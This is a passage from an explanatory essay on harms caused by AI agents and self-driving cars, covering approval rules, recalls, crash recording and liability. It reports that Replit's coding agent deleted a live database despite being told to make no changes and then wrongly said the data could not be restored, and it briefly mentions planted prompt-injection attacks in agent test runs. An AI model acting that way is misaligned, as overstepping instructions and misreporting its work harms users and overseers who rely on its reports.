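| R4 | Nobody can recall or make up for it | Sending private data to an outsider | Never act without explicit approval |

An action counts as R1 only if the system has recorded the full earlier state, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The scheme treats unfamiliar actions as R4, which is sensible but means more interruptions.

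Waghmare and Sufi tested their approval rule on records of 2,158 earlier runs by an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In some of these runs, attackers had planted instructions meant to misdirect the agent. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. Their rule would have required approval before all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval whenever the agent was about to change something. Their rule covered the other 11 because it treated web browsing as a possible way to leak data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their rule would have required approval 1,904 times and the simpler one 1,895 times.

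This is modest evidence. Nobody was there to answer the requests, so the replay does not measure how many attacks people would have stopped. More than 1.5 requests per harmless run could also teach users to click "yes" without reading. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn about this habit and recommend saving human attention for consequential steps that are hard to reverse. They add that a request for approval is useless if it appears after the payment has gone through.

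Even the classes are hard to assign. Sufi used AI to help review 148 of the project's draft ratings and agreed with 75. He thought most of the others were too lenient. The same command can also belong in different classes. In the tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, although differences in the test setups may partly explain this.

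### Undoing a command and undoing its consequences

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told it to make no more changes. The agent said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and got it back. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones.

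Lemkin's data was recoverable because the system had kept an earlier copy. The agent was wrong about whether its action could be reversed, which is a good reason to have someone check the recovery method before the agent starts work. Restoring the database would not have undone everything if, for example, a hospital relying on it had sent a patient home while her records were missing.

Restoring a copy can also do new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent changed a file and someone else then edited another paragraph. Restoring the old copy removed the agent's change but also erased the other person's work in all four tests. A method that compared and merged the versions kept that work. When both edits were on the same line, this method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Undoing a mistake safely therefore requires checking what has happened since, just as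 an exchange cancelling a trade has to consider a trader who has already sold the shares.

Some designers try to show users these limits. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built an interface that labels an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible, and they warn that a saved checkpoint is "not time travel". In a study with 37 people, the interface increased users' trust and their sense that they could recover from errors, though the agent's results were the same as with an ordinary chat interface. Clear labels may give users better grounds for that trust, but only if the labels are correct.

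The person harmed by an agent is often someone other than its user, such as a passenger whose booking it cancels. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that only two clearly described recovery and only one clearly described how to challenge an action. Companies may have unpublished procedures, but an affected passenger is unlikely to find them.

### Light braking and the minimal risk condition

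A car cannot undo a collision, but it can often avoid committing fully to one response. Suppose its software detects what may be a pedestrian 25 metres ahead at 50 km/h and needs one more second to confirm it. If the car keeps its speed during that second and then brakes at 7 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. If it brakes at 3 m/s² during the check and then at 7 m/s², it stops about 4 metres short. (Both figures ignore brake response time.) If the check finds nobody there, the car has slowed to 39 km/h and can speed up again.

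Light braking can still cause a crash, for instance on ice or with a lorry close behind, so it needs to be gentler in those conditions.

When an automated driving system can't continue, perhaps because a sensor has failed or fog has come down, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. The car may stop in its lane, pull over or drive on slowly to a safer place. Stopping in the lane is fairly safe on a quiet street but very dangerous on a motorway. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but it means moving again, possibly with damaged sensors or a poor model of what has just happened.

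### The pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise. Carrier Management (2024) summarises the findings of Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to examine the crash. The driverless car slowed slightly just before it hit her, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped. Most of her body was out of the lidar's view, and the software lost track of her.

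The software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and moved the car forward about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph, to reach the kerb. The car dragged the woman, who was underneath it, along the road. She suffered severe injuries, and Cruise left the manoeuvre out of its early accounts to some regulators (Fortune, 2024).

The car was following a rule set in advance. According to a recall report that Cruise filed with NHTSA, the software chose whether to pull over or stay still based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car would have stayed where it was if the software had classified the collision correctly, but the rule had no adequate protection against a misclassification. Pulling over would have achieved little even if nobody had been under the car. It was already in the lane next to the kerb and had misjudged its position, according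 to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

The first impact left the car very little time to react. Once it had stopped, its situation was much more like the defibrillator's. Waiting would probably have blocked a lane, but it would also have brought better information, and the car could still have pulled over a minute later. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera from the impact until the final stop, so a remote employee who looked at the picture might have realised where she was.

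Robotaxis that stop in the road can hold up ambulances and fire engines, and a rule that a car must never move after a collision would be dangerous on a railway crossing or beside a fire. Under a better rule, a car that may have hit a person would stay still, turn on its hazard lights and call someone to look. It would move sooner only if it had good evidence that staying put was more dangerous. The software would have to do this whenever it couldn't rule out that someone was under the car, because in San Francisco the software had lost track of the woman before it decided to pull over.

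## Learning from harm through records, investigations and recalls

After a self-driving car hits someone, an investigation can lead the company to correct the software before another of its cars makes the same mistake, though it can't help the person already hit. Preventing a repeat requires the car to record the event, someone to report it, investigators to find the cause, and the company to change the software and check that the change worked. Most of the times below come from a 2025 case in which Waymo's cars illegally drove past stopped school buses.

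| Step | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The car saves its sensor data | Seconds |
| Report | Waymo tells NHTSA that one of its cars has hit a child in Santa Monica | Same day, with the formal report five days later |
| Investigate | NHTSA opens an investigation after a Waymo passes a school bus in Atlanta | 25 days after the incident |
| Find the cause | Waymo's engineers identify a fault and a company committee approves a correction | 38 days after the first known incident |
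| Change the software | Waymo updates the fleet | 12 days |
| Check the change | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate | Nearly a year after the update |

Some investigations take much longer. The NTSB took 20 months to publish its report on the Tempe crash.

Cars usually keep driving while a fault is investigated and fixed. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives the fleet's mileage as about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known school-bus incident and the end of the software update. Few of those miles were near a school bus, but every child getting off a bus near one of the cars was relying on software with a known or discoverable fault.

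### The Molly problem

ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), from a focus group at the UN's telecommunications agency, uses the example of a young girl called Molly to examine what a self-driving car should record. Molly is crossing the road alone when an empty self-driving car hits her, and nobody sees it happen. She may be dead or too young to explain what happened, so the only evidence may belong to the company whose car hit her.

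The focus group's survey asked about three actions based on the duties of human drivers in the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic: stopping at the scene, calling the police and recording what happened. The great majority thought that self-driving cars would do all three, and people felt strongly that they should. They judged a crash more harshly if the car lacked these abilities, even when this made no difference to the victim. They were also willing to pay for the equipment, but less willing than their stated preferences would suggest. ITU takes this as a sign that the market alone may not provide the equipment. A simpler reason to expect the same result is that the people who buy the car are not the families of those it hits, such as Molly's parents.

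The car must first detect that it has hit someone. The focus group suggests that, if the car might miss some collisions, respecting people's preferences would mean avoiding manoeuvres after which a collision could go undetected. That seems the wrong remedy, since the car could end up choosing a more dangerous manoeuvre just because its result would be easier to detect. Better sensors would avoid this conflict between safety and detection.

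Investigators need to know when the car first detected Molly, when it classified her as a pedestrian, what it predicted she would do and which other hazards it was tracking. The focus group also wants companies to record near-collisions, which are far more common than crashes and can reveal the same faults.

### What cars have to record

Investigators cannot answer most of these questions with data from ordinary crash recorders. The EU has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024, while American rules specify what a recorder must store but don't require carmakers to fit one. A typical recorder stores the car's speed, braking and similar data for the last five seconds before a crash. In December 2024, NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds for future cars. In Tempe, a five-second record would have missed the software's first classification of the woman, and the recorder would not have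 stored classifications at all.

A recorder of this kind might not even react to Molly. It normally saves data when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. If a car of mass M travelling at speed v hits a child of mass m and carries her along, it slows by

Δv = v × m / (M + m).

When a 2,000 kg car hits a 30 kg child at 50 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 0.7 km/h. Hard braking would take off nearly 4 km/h more during the 0.15 seconds over which the car's event data recorder measures the change in speed, but the total would still be too small to trigger the recorder. Unless something else triggers it, such as an airbag or a pop-up bonnet, the recorder may save nothing.

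Some laws require more from automated cars.

| Rule | Applies to | What the car must keep |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated driving on motorways | The time and software version when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision |
| California Vehicle Code | Self-driving cars in public service | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, preserved for three years |
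| German Road Traffic Act | Cars that drive themselves without a driver | Position, speed, software status, weather and other data, including in crashes, near-crashes and unplanned swerves |

The Regulation 157 record mainly shows whether the driver or the system was in control. That matters in a dispute between a driver and a carmaker, but Molly's car had no driver. California's rule suits her case much better because engineers can rerun the software on the saved sensor data and see where it went wrong.

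### Reporting and Cruise's omission

American companies have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA since 2021 under its Standing General Order. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report a crash if an automated driving system was in use shortly beforehand and any of the following happened: someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. They report less serious crashes monthly. The earlier version allowed one day for the first report of a serious crash. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency about the Santa Monica collision the same day.

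The order is valuable only if the reports are complete. Cruise's staff knew by the morning after the San Francisco crash in October 2023 that the car had dragged the woman, but the company's report to NHTSA that day left this out. According to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with California's motor vehicle department that same day. Cruise tried to play a video of the crash at the meeting, but a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the dragging, and Cruise did not mention it. The department said it learned from another government agency that the car had moved a second time, and that it received the full footage ten days after the meeting.

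Omitting the dragging concealed the part of the crash that Cruise most needed to correct. A human driver had hit the woman first, so without the dragging, the crash looked like bad luck for Cruise, and officials had little reason to ask about its rule for pulling over. Cruise recalled the software in November 2023.

Several authorities penalised Cruise:

- California's motor vehicle department suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash.
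- California's utilities commission fined it $112,500 in June 2024.
- NHTSA fined it $1.5 million that September and put it under closer supervision.
- In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

The payments came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. Losing the permits was far more serious, so the threat of suspension is probably a better incentive to report honestly than the fines were. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, for reasons that included the cost of expanding it and growing competition. Regulators could also require companies to send the recording with the written report, so officials wouldn't have to rely on the company's description.

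### Investigating without assigning blame

Penalties can make people reluctant to admit mistakes. The NTSB tries to avoid this problem by looking for causes and recommending changes, without deciding who is legally at fault. It can't fine a company or order a recall, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. An engineer who tells the NTSB that she ignored a warning therefore has less to fear than if she told NHTSA, which can demand answers, impose fines and order a recall. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors whose job, like the NTSB's, does not include establishing blame or liability.

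A no-blame investigation doesn't protect anyone from other authorities, and prosecutors charged the safety driver in the Tempe crash. Such an investigation also depends on the company's cooperation, because outsiders rarely understand its software well enough to investigate alone. The NTSB therefore makes companies "parties" to its investigations, and they supply data and technical staff. This gives a company some chance to shape the account of its failure, but NTSB staff write the report, and the Tempe report criticized Uber.

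NHTSA can use its enforcement powers to force a reluctant company to act, but the company's lawyers will vet every answer. NHTSA and the NTSB have both investigated Waymo's conduct around school buses.

### Waymo's cars and school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down its left side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. The incident had not been reported under the crash-reporting order because there had been no crash.

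Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars were already programmed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what others would do, and some cars then classified themselves as blocking the school bus and moved off. Faults like this one, which appear in an older feature only after engineers change another part of the system, are hard to find by testing each part on its own.

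Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December it decided to issue a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which it filed on 10 December. The filing put the defect and the correction on the public record. A recall of this kind doesn't require taking the cars off the road, and Waymo had already updated all of them.

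The Austin school district's buses carry cameras that film passing cars, which gave the district its own evidence. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD counted 19 violations by 20 November, about 1.5 a week since the school year began. Five happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving in the early morning and late afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to.

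Some of the cars may not have received the update yet, so those five violations are weaker evidence against it than they appear. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo already believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

On 12 January 2026, nearly two months after Waymo finished the update, another of its cars came upon a school bus in Austin at 7.55 a.m., during hours the district had asked Waymo to avoid. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car stopped and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

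The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but according to its preliminary account, the car had stopped correctly and a person overrode it. This is troubling because remote staff are supposed to be most useful when a car is stationary and they have time to look. Preventing this error would require better training, better images or a rule that the car stays stopped whenever it detects a stop arm, rather than a correction to how the software handles blocked buses.

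### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus incidents. Waymo finished a corrective update on 17 November 2025, but "a majority" of the incidents identified in the earlier investigation happened after that date, according to the filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

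NHTSA may close a query without further action or press for a new or wider recall, and opening one does not mean it has found that the correction failed. An unrelated query, listed in NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025), lasted five and a half months.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". That could be true even if NHTSA is right, because the later incidents might all have happened between November and March. In that case, the first correction was inadequate but further changes may have solved the problem. However, the lack of citations is limited evidence of improvement, because schools were closed for much of the summer and a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a ticket.

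NHTSA's "majority" is hard to interpret too. Suppose there were 12 incidents in the two months before the correction and 18 in the six months after it. Most would have come afterwards, even though the monthly rate fell from six to three. Outsiders can't compare the real rates because the filing marks the total as confidential. Even a halved rate would not show whether the correction was adequate, since the recall was supposed to stop cars from driving past school buses altogether.

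### Checking that a correction works

A company can first replay the recorded incidents with the new software, as Uber did after Tempe. A successful replay shows only that the software handles those incidents, so engineers should also vary the position of the bus, the lighting and the children's movements. After release, they need to watch for vehicles repeating the behaviour on the road.

School-bus violations were common enough that such monitoring could quickly show whether a correction worked. If Waymo's cars in Austin had continued to commit 1.5 violations a week, the chance of two weeks without one would have been e⁻³, or about 5%. Two weeks without a violation would have been good evidence that the correction was helping. Twenty such weeks would have shown, with the same confidence, that it had cut the rate of violations by at least nine-tenths. Both conclusions assume that the cars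 met about as many buses as before. No company could check a correction for a rare fatal error this way, so harmless violations and near-misses are especially valuable as evidence.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two rounds of incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars in motorway construction zones. After six incidents in Phoenix in April, Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had put new precautions in place. Seven cars then entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, and Waymo restricted motorway driving again the next day. By 29 June, it had updated the software in all its driverless cars.

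Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents in the autumn, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In response, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles in November. It has no final fix yet, so the cars are still off motorways.

Restricting the cars works sooner than correcting the software because nobody has to understand the fault first. Waymo took a day to restrict motorway driving in May and about six weeks to finish updating the software. If Waymo had kept its cars away from Austin's school routes for a few hours a day, it would have lost some fares but protected children while engineers found out whether the correction worked.

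### Avride's recall

Avride offers robotaxi rides through Uber in Dallas with a human operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after reports Avride was required to file described 16 crashes, one with an alleged minor injury. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) says videos show Avride's cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for stopped ones and hitting stationary objects.

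Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles in August. The company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that the software could move a car sideways without leaving enough room, sometimes with so little warning that the operator had no time to intervene. Avride had finished installing the main corrections on 27 April, before NHTSA opened its investigation.

| | Waymo's school-bus recall | Avride's recall |
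|---|---|---|
| What prompted the investigation | A media report | The company's crash reports |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 223 |
| Main correction finished | 17 November 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
| Recall filed | 23 days later | Nearly four months later |
| Later developments | NHTSA query after further incidents | An extra collision warning for operators |

Avride linked its earlier updates to a single safety defect only when it answered NHTSA's questions. To do so, it reviewed the crashes together with near-misses and cases where the automated system had disengaged. A company that changes its software every few weeks may correct a dangerous fault without recognising it as one, and then nobody outside the company learns about it. In Avride's case, the reporting rule led to a public account of the fault even though the company had already corrected it.

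But the recall covers only sideways movements, while NHTSA was also investigating cars that hit things straight ahead of them. Avride's description of the cause, that the software could make inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence", is also much vaguer than Waymo's. The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving automated machines, lists no steps in the case after the recall. It is too early to call Avride's correction more successful than Waymo's, especially since Avride's fleet is much smaller and any remaining fault has had fewer chances to appear.

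### The injured person's part

When a tribunal overturned a Robodebt demand, it helped one person. Waymo changed more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, which helps the next child getting off a bus far more than a ruling about a single car would.

The person already harmed may have no part in this process. An appeal starts with her complaint and reviews whether the decision was wrong in her case, whereas NHTSA looks for a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. It might find none if a crash resulted from circumstances unlikely to recur. She can send NHTSA a complaint or petition it to investigate, but NHTSA can refuse to do so. NTSB rules limit the parties to an investigation to organisations and people who can offer useful technical help, and exclude anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The Austin school district, which is a party to the school-bus investigation along with Waymo,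 has buses, cameras and lawyers that a parent reporting one frightening incident usually lacks.

Even recall notices may not reach the people a defect puts at risk. American law requires manufacturers to notify the owners of defective vehicles, which makes sense when families own them. Waymo owned every car in the school-bus recall, so it concluded in its filing that it had no owners to notify. The law did not require it to write to the parents of children whose buses the cars had passed.

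Regulators could give injured people a larger role without slowing down urgent corrections. An injured pedestrian could have the right to see the car's recording, submit her own evidence and receive a written explanation of what the company had changed. Companies would object that recordings contain trade secrets and other people's faces, but an official could remove those before releasing the rest. An investigation that lasts months leaves plenty of time for this.

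## Compensation, liability and blame

A pedestrian who survives being hit by a self-driving car may need surgery, carers and a house without stairs, and compensation can pay for all of these. If she dies, any compensation goes to other people. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2019, for example, a jury awarded the victim's parents $59 million for their own pain and suffering (law firm Hanson Bridgett, 2025).

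Courts in England and Wales might have awarded them very little. Ministers set the fixed sum for bereavement there at £15,120 in 2020, and parents cannot claim it for a daughter of 22. They could recover funeral costs, and anyone who depended on her income could claim for its loss. A death can therefore cost the person who caused it less than a serious injury would have.

Low damages also weaken the other purpose of making companies pay, which is to make them careful. Steven Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, sets out the economics. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident does. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will choose the x that minimises

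x + p(x) × h,

which is also the best choice for society. But this works only if damages equal the harm. Suppose that preventing a death is worth $13 million, close to the figure American transport officials use, and that each death costs a company $4 million in damages. A $15 million improvement that prevents two deaths is worth $26 million, but it saves the company only $8 million. If damages were the company's only concern, it would not make the improvement.

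### Lawsuits afterwards or rules beforehand

A government can also set safety rules and enforce them before anyone is hurt. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; journal version 1984) compares this approach with liability, the duty to pay for harm afterwards, and identifies four factors that determine which works better.

The first consideration in choosing between liability and regulation is who knows more about the risk. Liability has an advantage when the company knows more than officials do, because the company can look for the cheapest precaution while officials may order the wrong one. A robotaxi company understands its own software better than a regulator does. But neither can measure a new car's fatal crash rate before release, and the prospect of a lawsuit doesn't help if the company overlooks a fault it had plenty of chances to find, as Uber did in Tempe.

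Liability also deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. If a faulty update caused ten injuries costing $20 million each, a start-up with $50 million could pay only a quarter of the $200 million bill, while Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, could pay all of it. Governments can require smaller companies to carry insurance, and an insurer can charge careless companies more if it can tell which they are. If it can't judge the software, it may charge careful and careless companies much the same.

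The third factor is the chance of escaping a lawsuit. If a company pays for only a fraction q of the harm it causes, damages for a harm of size h would have to be h/q to give it the right incentive, so a company that escapes half the time should pay double. A robotaxi's owner is less likely to escape than a hit-and-run driver because the car records its surroundings and the owner must report serious crashes. But a family can't sue over a software fault it doesn't know about, which is one reason Cruise's omission of the dragging in San Francisco was so serious. Nobody sues over a near-miss either, although a regulator can act on one.

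Finally, lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, so ordinary insurance would be a better way to help victims if deterrence didn't matter. Still, courts incur these costs only after someone is hurt, whereas regulators must check safe companies too. Shavell (2012) argues that this makes the negligence rule cheaper to enforce than regulation and lets courts examine conduct in more detail. The cost advantage is smaller for robotaxis, because one inspection of the software covers every car that runs it.

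Liability probably works well against a large robotaxi company for harms like dented doors and broken wrists. The case for regulating in advance is much stronger for fatal errors, because damages may fall far short of the harm and no lawsuit can start until somebody has died. Governments can use both, with regulators setting minimum safety standards and lawsuits penalising companies for dangers the regulators missed.

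### What an injured person has to prove

A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car that braked half a second late would have to prove different things under different laws.

| Type of claim | What she must prove | Who pays her |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone failed to take reasonable care, and this caused her injury | The careless person or company, usually through an insurer |
| Product liability | The car or its software was defective, and the defect caused her injury | The manufacturer |
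| Insurer pays first | The car was driving itself and caused the accident | The car's insurer |

Negligence law works surprisingly well against human drivers. Goudkamp explains in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that courts across the common-law world raised the standard of driving they required until it came close to liability without fault. In 1971 England's Court of Appeal held that even a learner must drive as well as a competent motorist. Judges sympathised with injured people and knew that drivers' compulsory insurance would cover the damages.

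A driverless car has no motorist to hold to that standard. The pedestrian would probably have to show that the company designed or tested the braking software carelessly, and she would need experts and the company's records to do so. If the company had taken reasonable care and missed the fault anyway, she would lose.

A negligence rule also gives a careful company no reason to consider how many people it injures as it grows. Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle* makes this point about a manufacturer whose defect rate is low enough to count as non-negligent. If a careful robotaxi company doubled its fleet, it might double the number of people its cars killed and still owe nothing. Under strict liability, which requires payment regardless of fault, it would have to count those deaths as a cost of expanding.

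A product liability claim concerns the car more than the people who made it. Florida, for example, has two tests for a defective design: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Most people expect a car to brake for a pedestrian, but a jury might not know whether to expect braking within 0.3 seconds or 0.8. Under the second test, the pedestrian would have to pay an expert to describe better braking software.

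### Britain's insurer-pays-first scheme

Britain has made compensation much simpler to claim. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, whose liability rules took effect in April 2021, the insurer must pay if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place. If the vehicle has no insurer, the owner pays. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

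The insurer may still have to prove that the braking software was defective, but it can afford experts, and the pedestrian doesn't have to wait for the result. The same insurer must cover both the car and the person in charge of it, so the pedestrian seldom needs to establish whether the car or the person was driving.

The 2018 Act covers only vehicles that the government recognises as able to drive themselves safely in at least some circumstances, and only while nobody needs to monitor them. It therefore excludes driver assistance, and Goudkamp thinks it would also exclude a car that had parked itself in a dangerous place. He notes that the Act has no rules about what data the cars must keep, although an insurer may need those data to recover its money.

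If insurers rarely sue manufacturers, car owners will keep paying for crashes through their premiums. A robotaxi company that owns its fleet and writes its own software would still save money by making the cars safer, but a family that owns one self-driving car would pay for faults it can't correct.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has kept the requirement to prove a defect but made it easier to meet. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. Older cars remain under the 1985 directive, unless a later change, which can be a software update, alters them substantially. The new rules matter to a pedestrian in several ways:

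- Software counts as a product, whether a company supplies it inside a car or separately.
- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own update introduces after the sale, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.
- If the claimant shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.
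- The court must also presume a defect if the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

Molly's parents, who have no witness to the collision, could use these rules to get the car's recording, but only if the car made one, since a court can't order a company to disclose data it never had. Manufacturers in many countries also keep a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and some will probably try it when the defect is in how a neural network behaves.

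The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over someone's carelessness with an AI system. In some cases, courts would have presumed that the carelessness caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims depend on national law. Many people injured on the road will not need to prove carelessness. In Germany, for instance, a vehicle's keeper generally has to pay for injuries the vehicle causes, even if nobody proves fault.

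### Benavides v. Tesla

The Florida case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, shows how a jury can divide responsibility between a person and a manufacturer. It concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that could steer and control the car's speed while the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes how the car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which then struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

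McGee settled separately with the victims' side. Their case against Tesla was that Autopilot should have refused to work on that road, used a camera to check that he was paying attention, and braked for hazards outside the car's lane. Tesla (2025) answered that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. McGee had admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, adds that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms and perhaps rear-end collisions.

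In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla owed its share of the compensation, plus punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate.

| | Jury's award | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | About $243 million |

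It mattered that the victims were bystanders, because under the rules in most American states, a driver who bore most of the fault would have collected nothing, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains. Most people killed in crashes linked to Autopilot have been the drivers. In the first trial over such a death, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. A manufacturer can therefore pay far less when a design flaw kills a driver than when the same flaw kills a bystander.

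The case also depended on who controlled the evidence. After the verdict, Tesla complained that the victims' lawyers had falsely told the jury that it had covered up crash data, and pointed out that the judge had earlier found no bad faith. But Electrek reports that in October 2025 she sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the victims' side did not exist. A family without such a researcher might never have seen the data.

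Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeal court to throw out the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would be about $128 million.

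Even if the verdict survives, it is only a rough guide to robotaxi cases. Much of the argument was about how Tesla should have kept a human driver attentive, which is irrelevant to a car without one. Someone hit by a robotaxi would have to show that the car itself drove badly. But its maker could not share the responsibility with a driver, whereas McGee was assigned two-thirds of it in the Tesla case.

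### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that when a machine kills someone, there may be nobody who deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the argument in 2007. Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that learns from experience and attacks soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers could not predict what it would learn, and may have warned the army of the risk. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose its target. The weapon chose the target, but punishing it would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible. He also believed that fighting a war ethically requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he thought using such weapons would be wrong.

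One reply is that people are often at fault for releasing the machine. Engineers who release software knowing that it may fail to recognise a pedestrian are reckless, and those who should have known are negligent. This argument fits Uber's one-second delay well, but not an error that no reasonable test would have found.

A second reply compares the machine to an institution. A government department can do something terrible that no official intended, and people still hold the department responsible. Those who believe there is a responsibility gap answer that an institution acts through people, whereas Sparrow's weapon acts for itself. That answer is weaker for emergency braking, because the company set the action threshold and chose the training data, and the car has much less freedom than the weapon Sparrow imagined.

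Companies could also accept responsibility in advance. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability whenever its cars were driving themselves. A promise like that settles who pays, but it's harder to see how someone can volunteer to be blameworthy for something that wasn't their fault.

Punishing someone requires that she did something wrong, but she can owe compensation simply because she caused the harm or benefited from the activity. Britain's insurers will pay for crashes in which they played no part. An injured pedestrian therefore need not be left with her own medical bills when nobody is morally responsible for the harm. But there may be nobody who can honestly admit to having wronged her, and philosophers disagree about how much moral value there is in righting a wrong through such an admission.

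### Who faced charges after the Tempe crash

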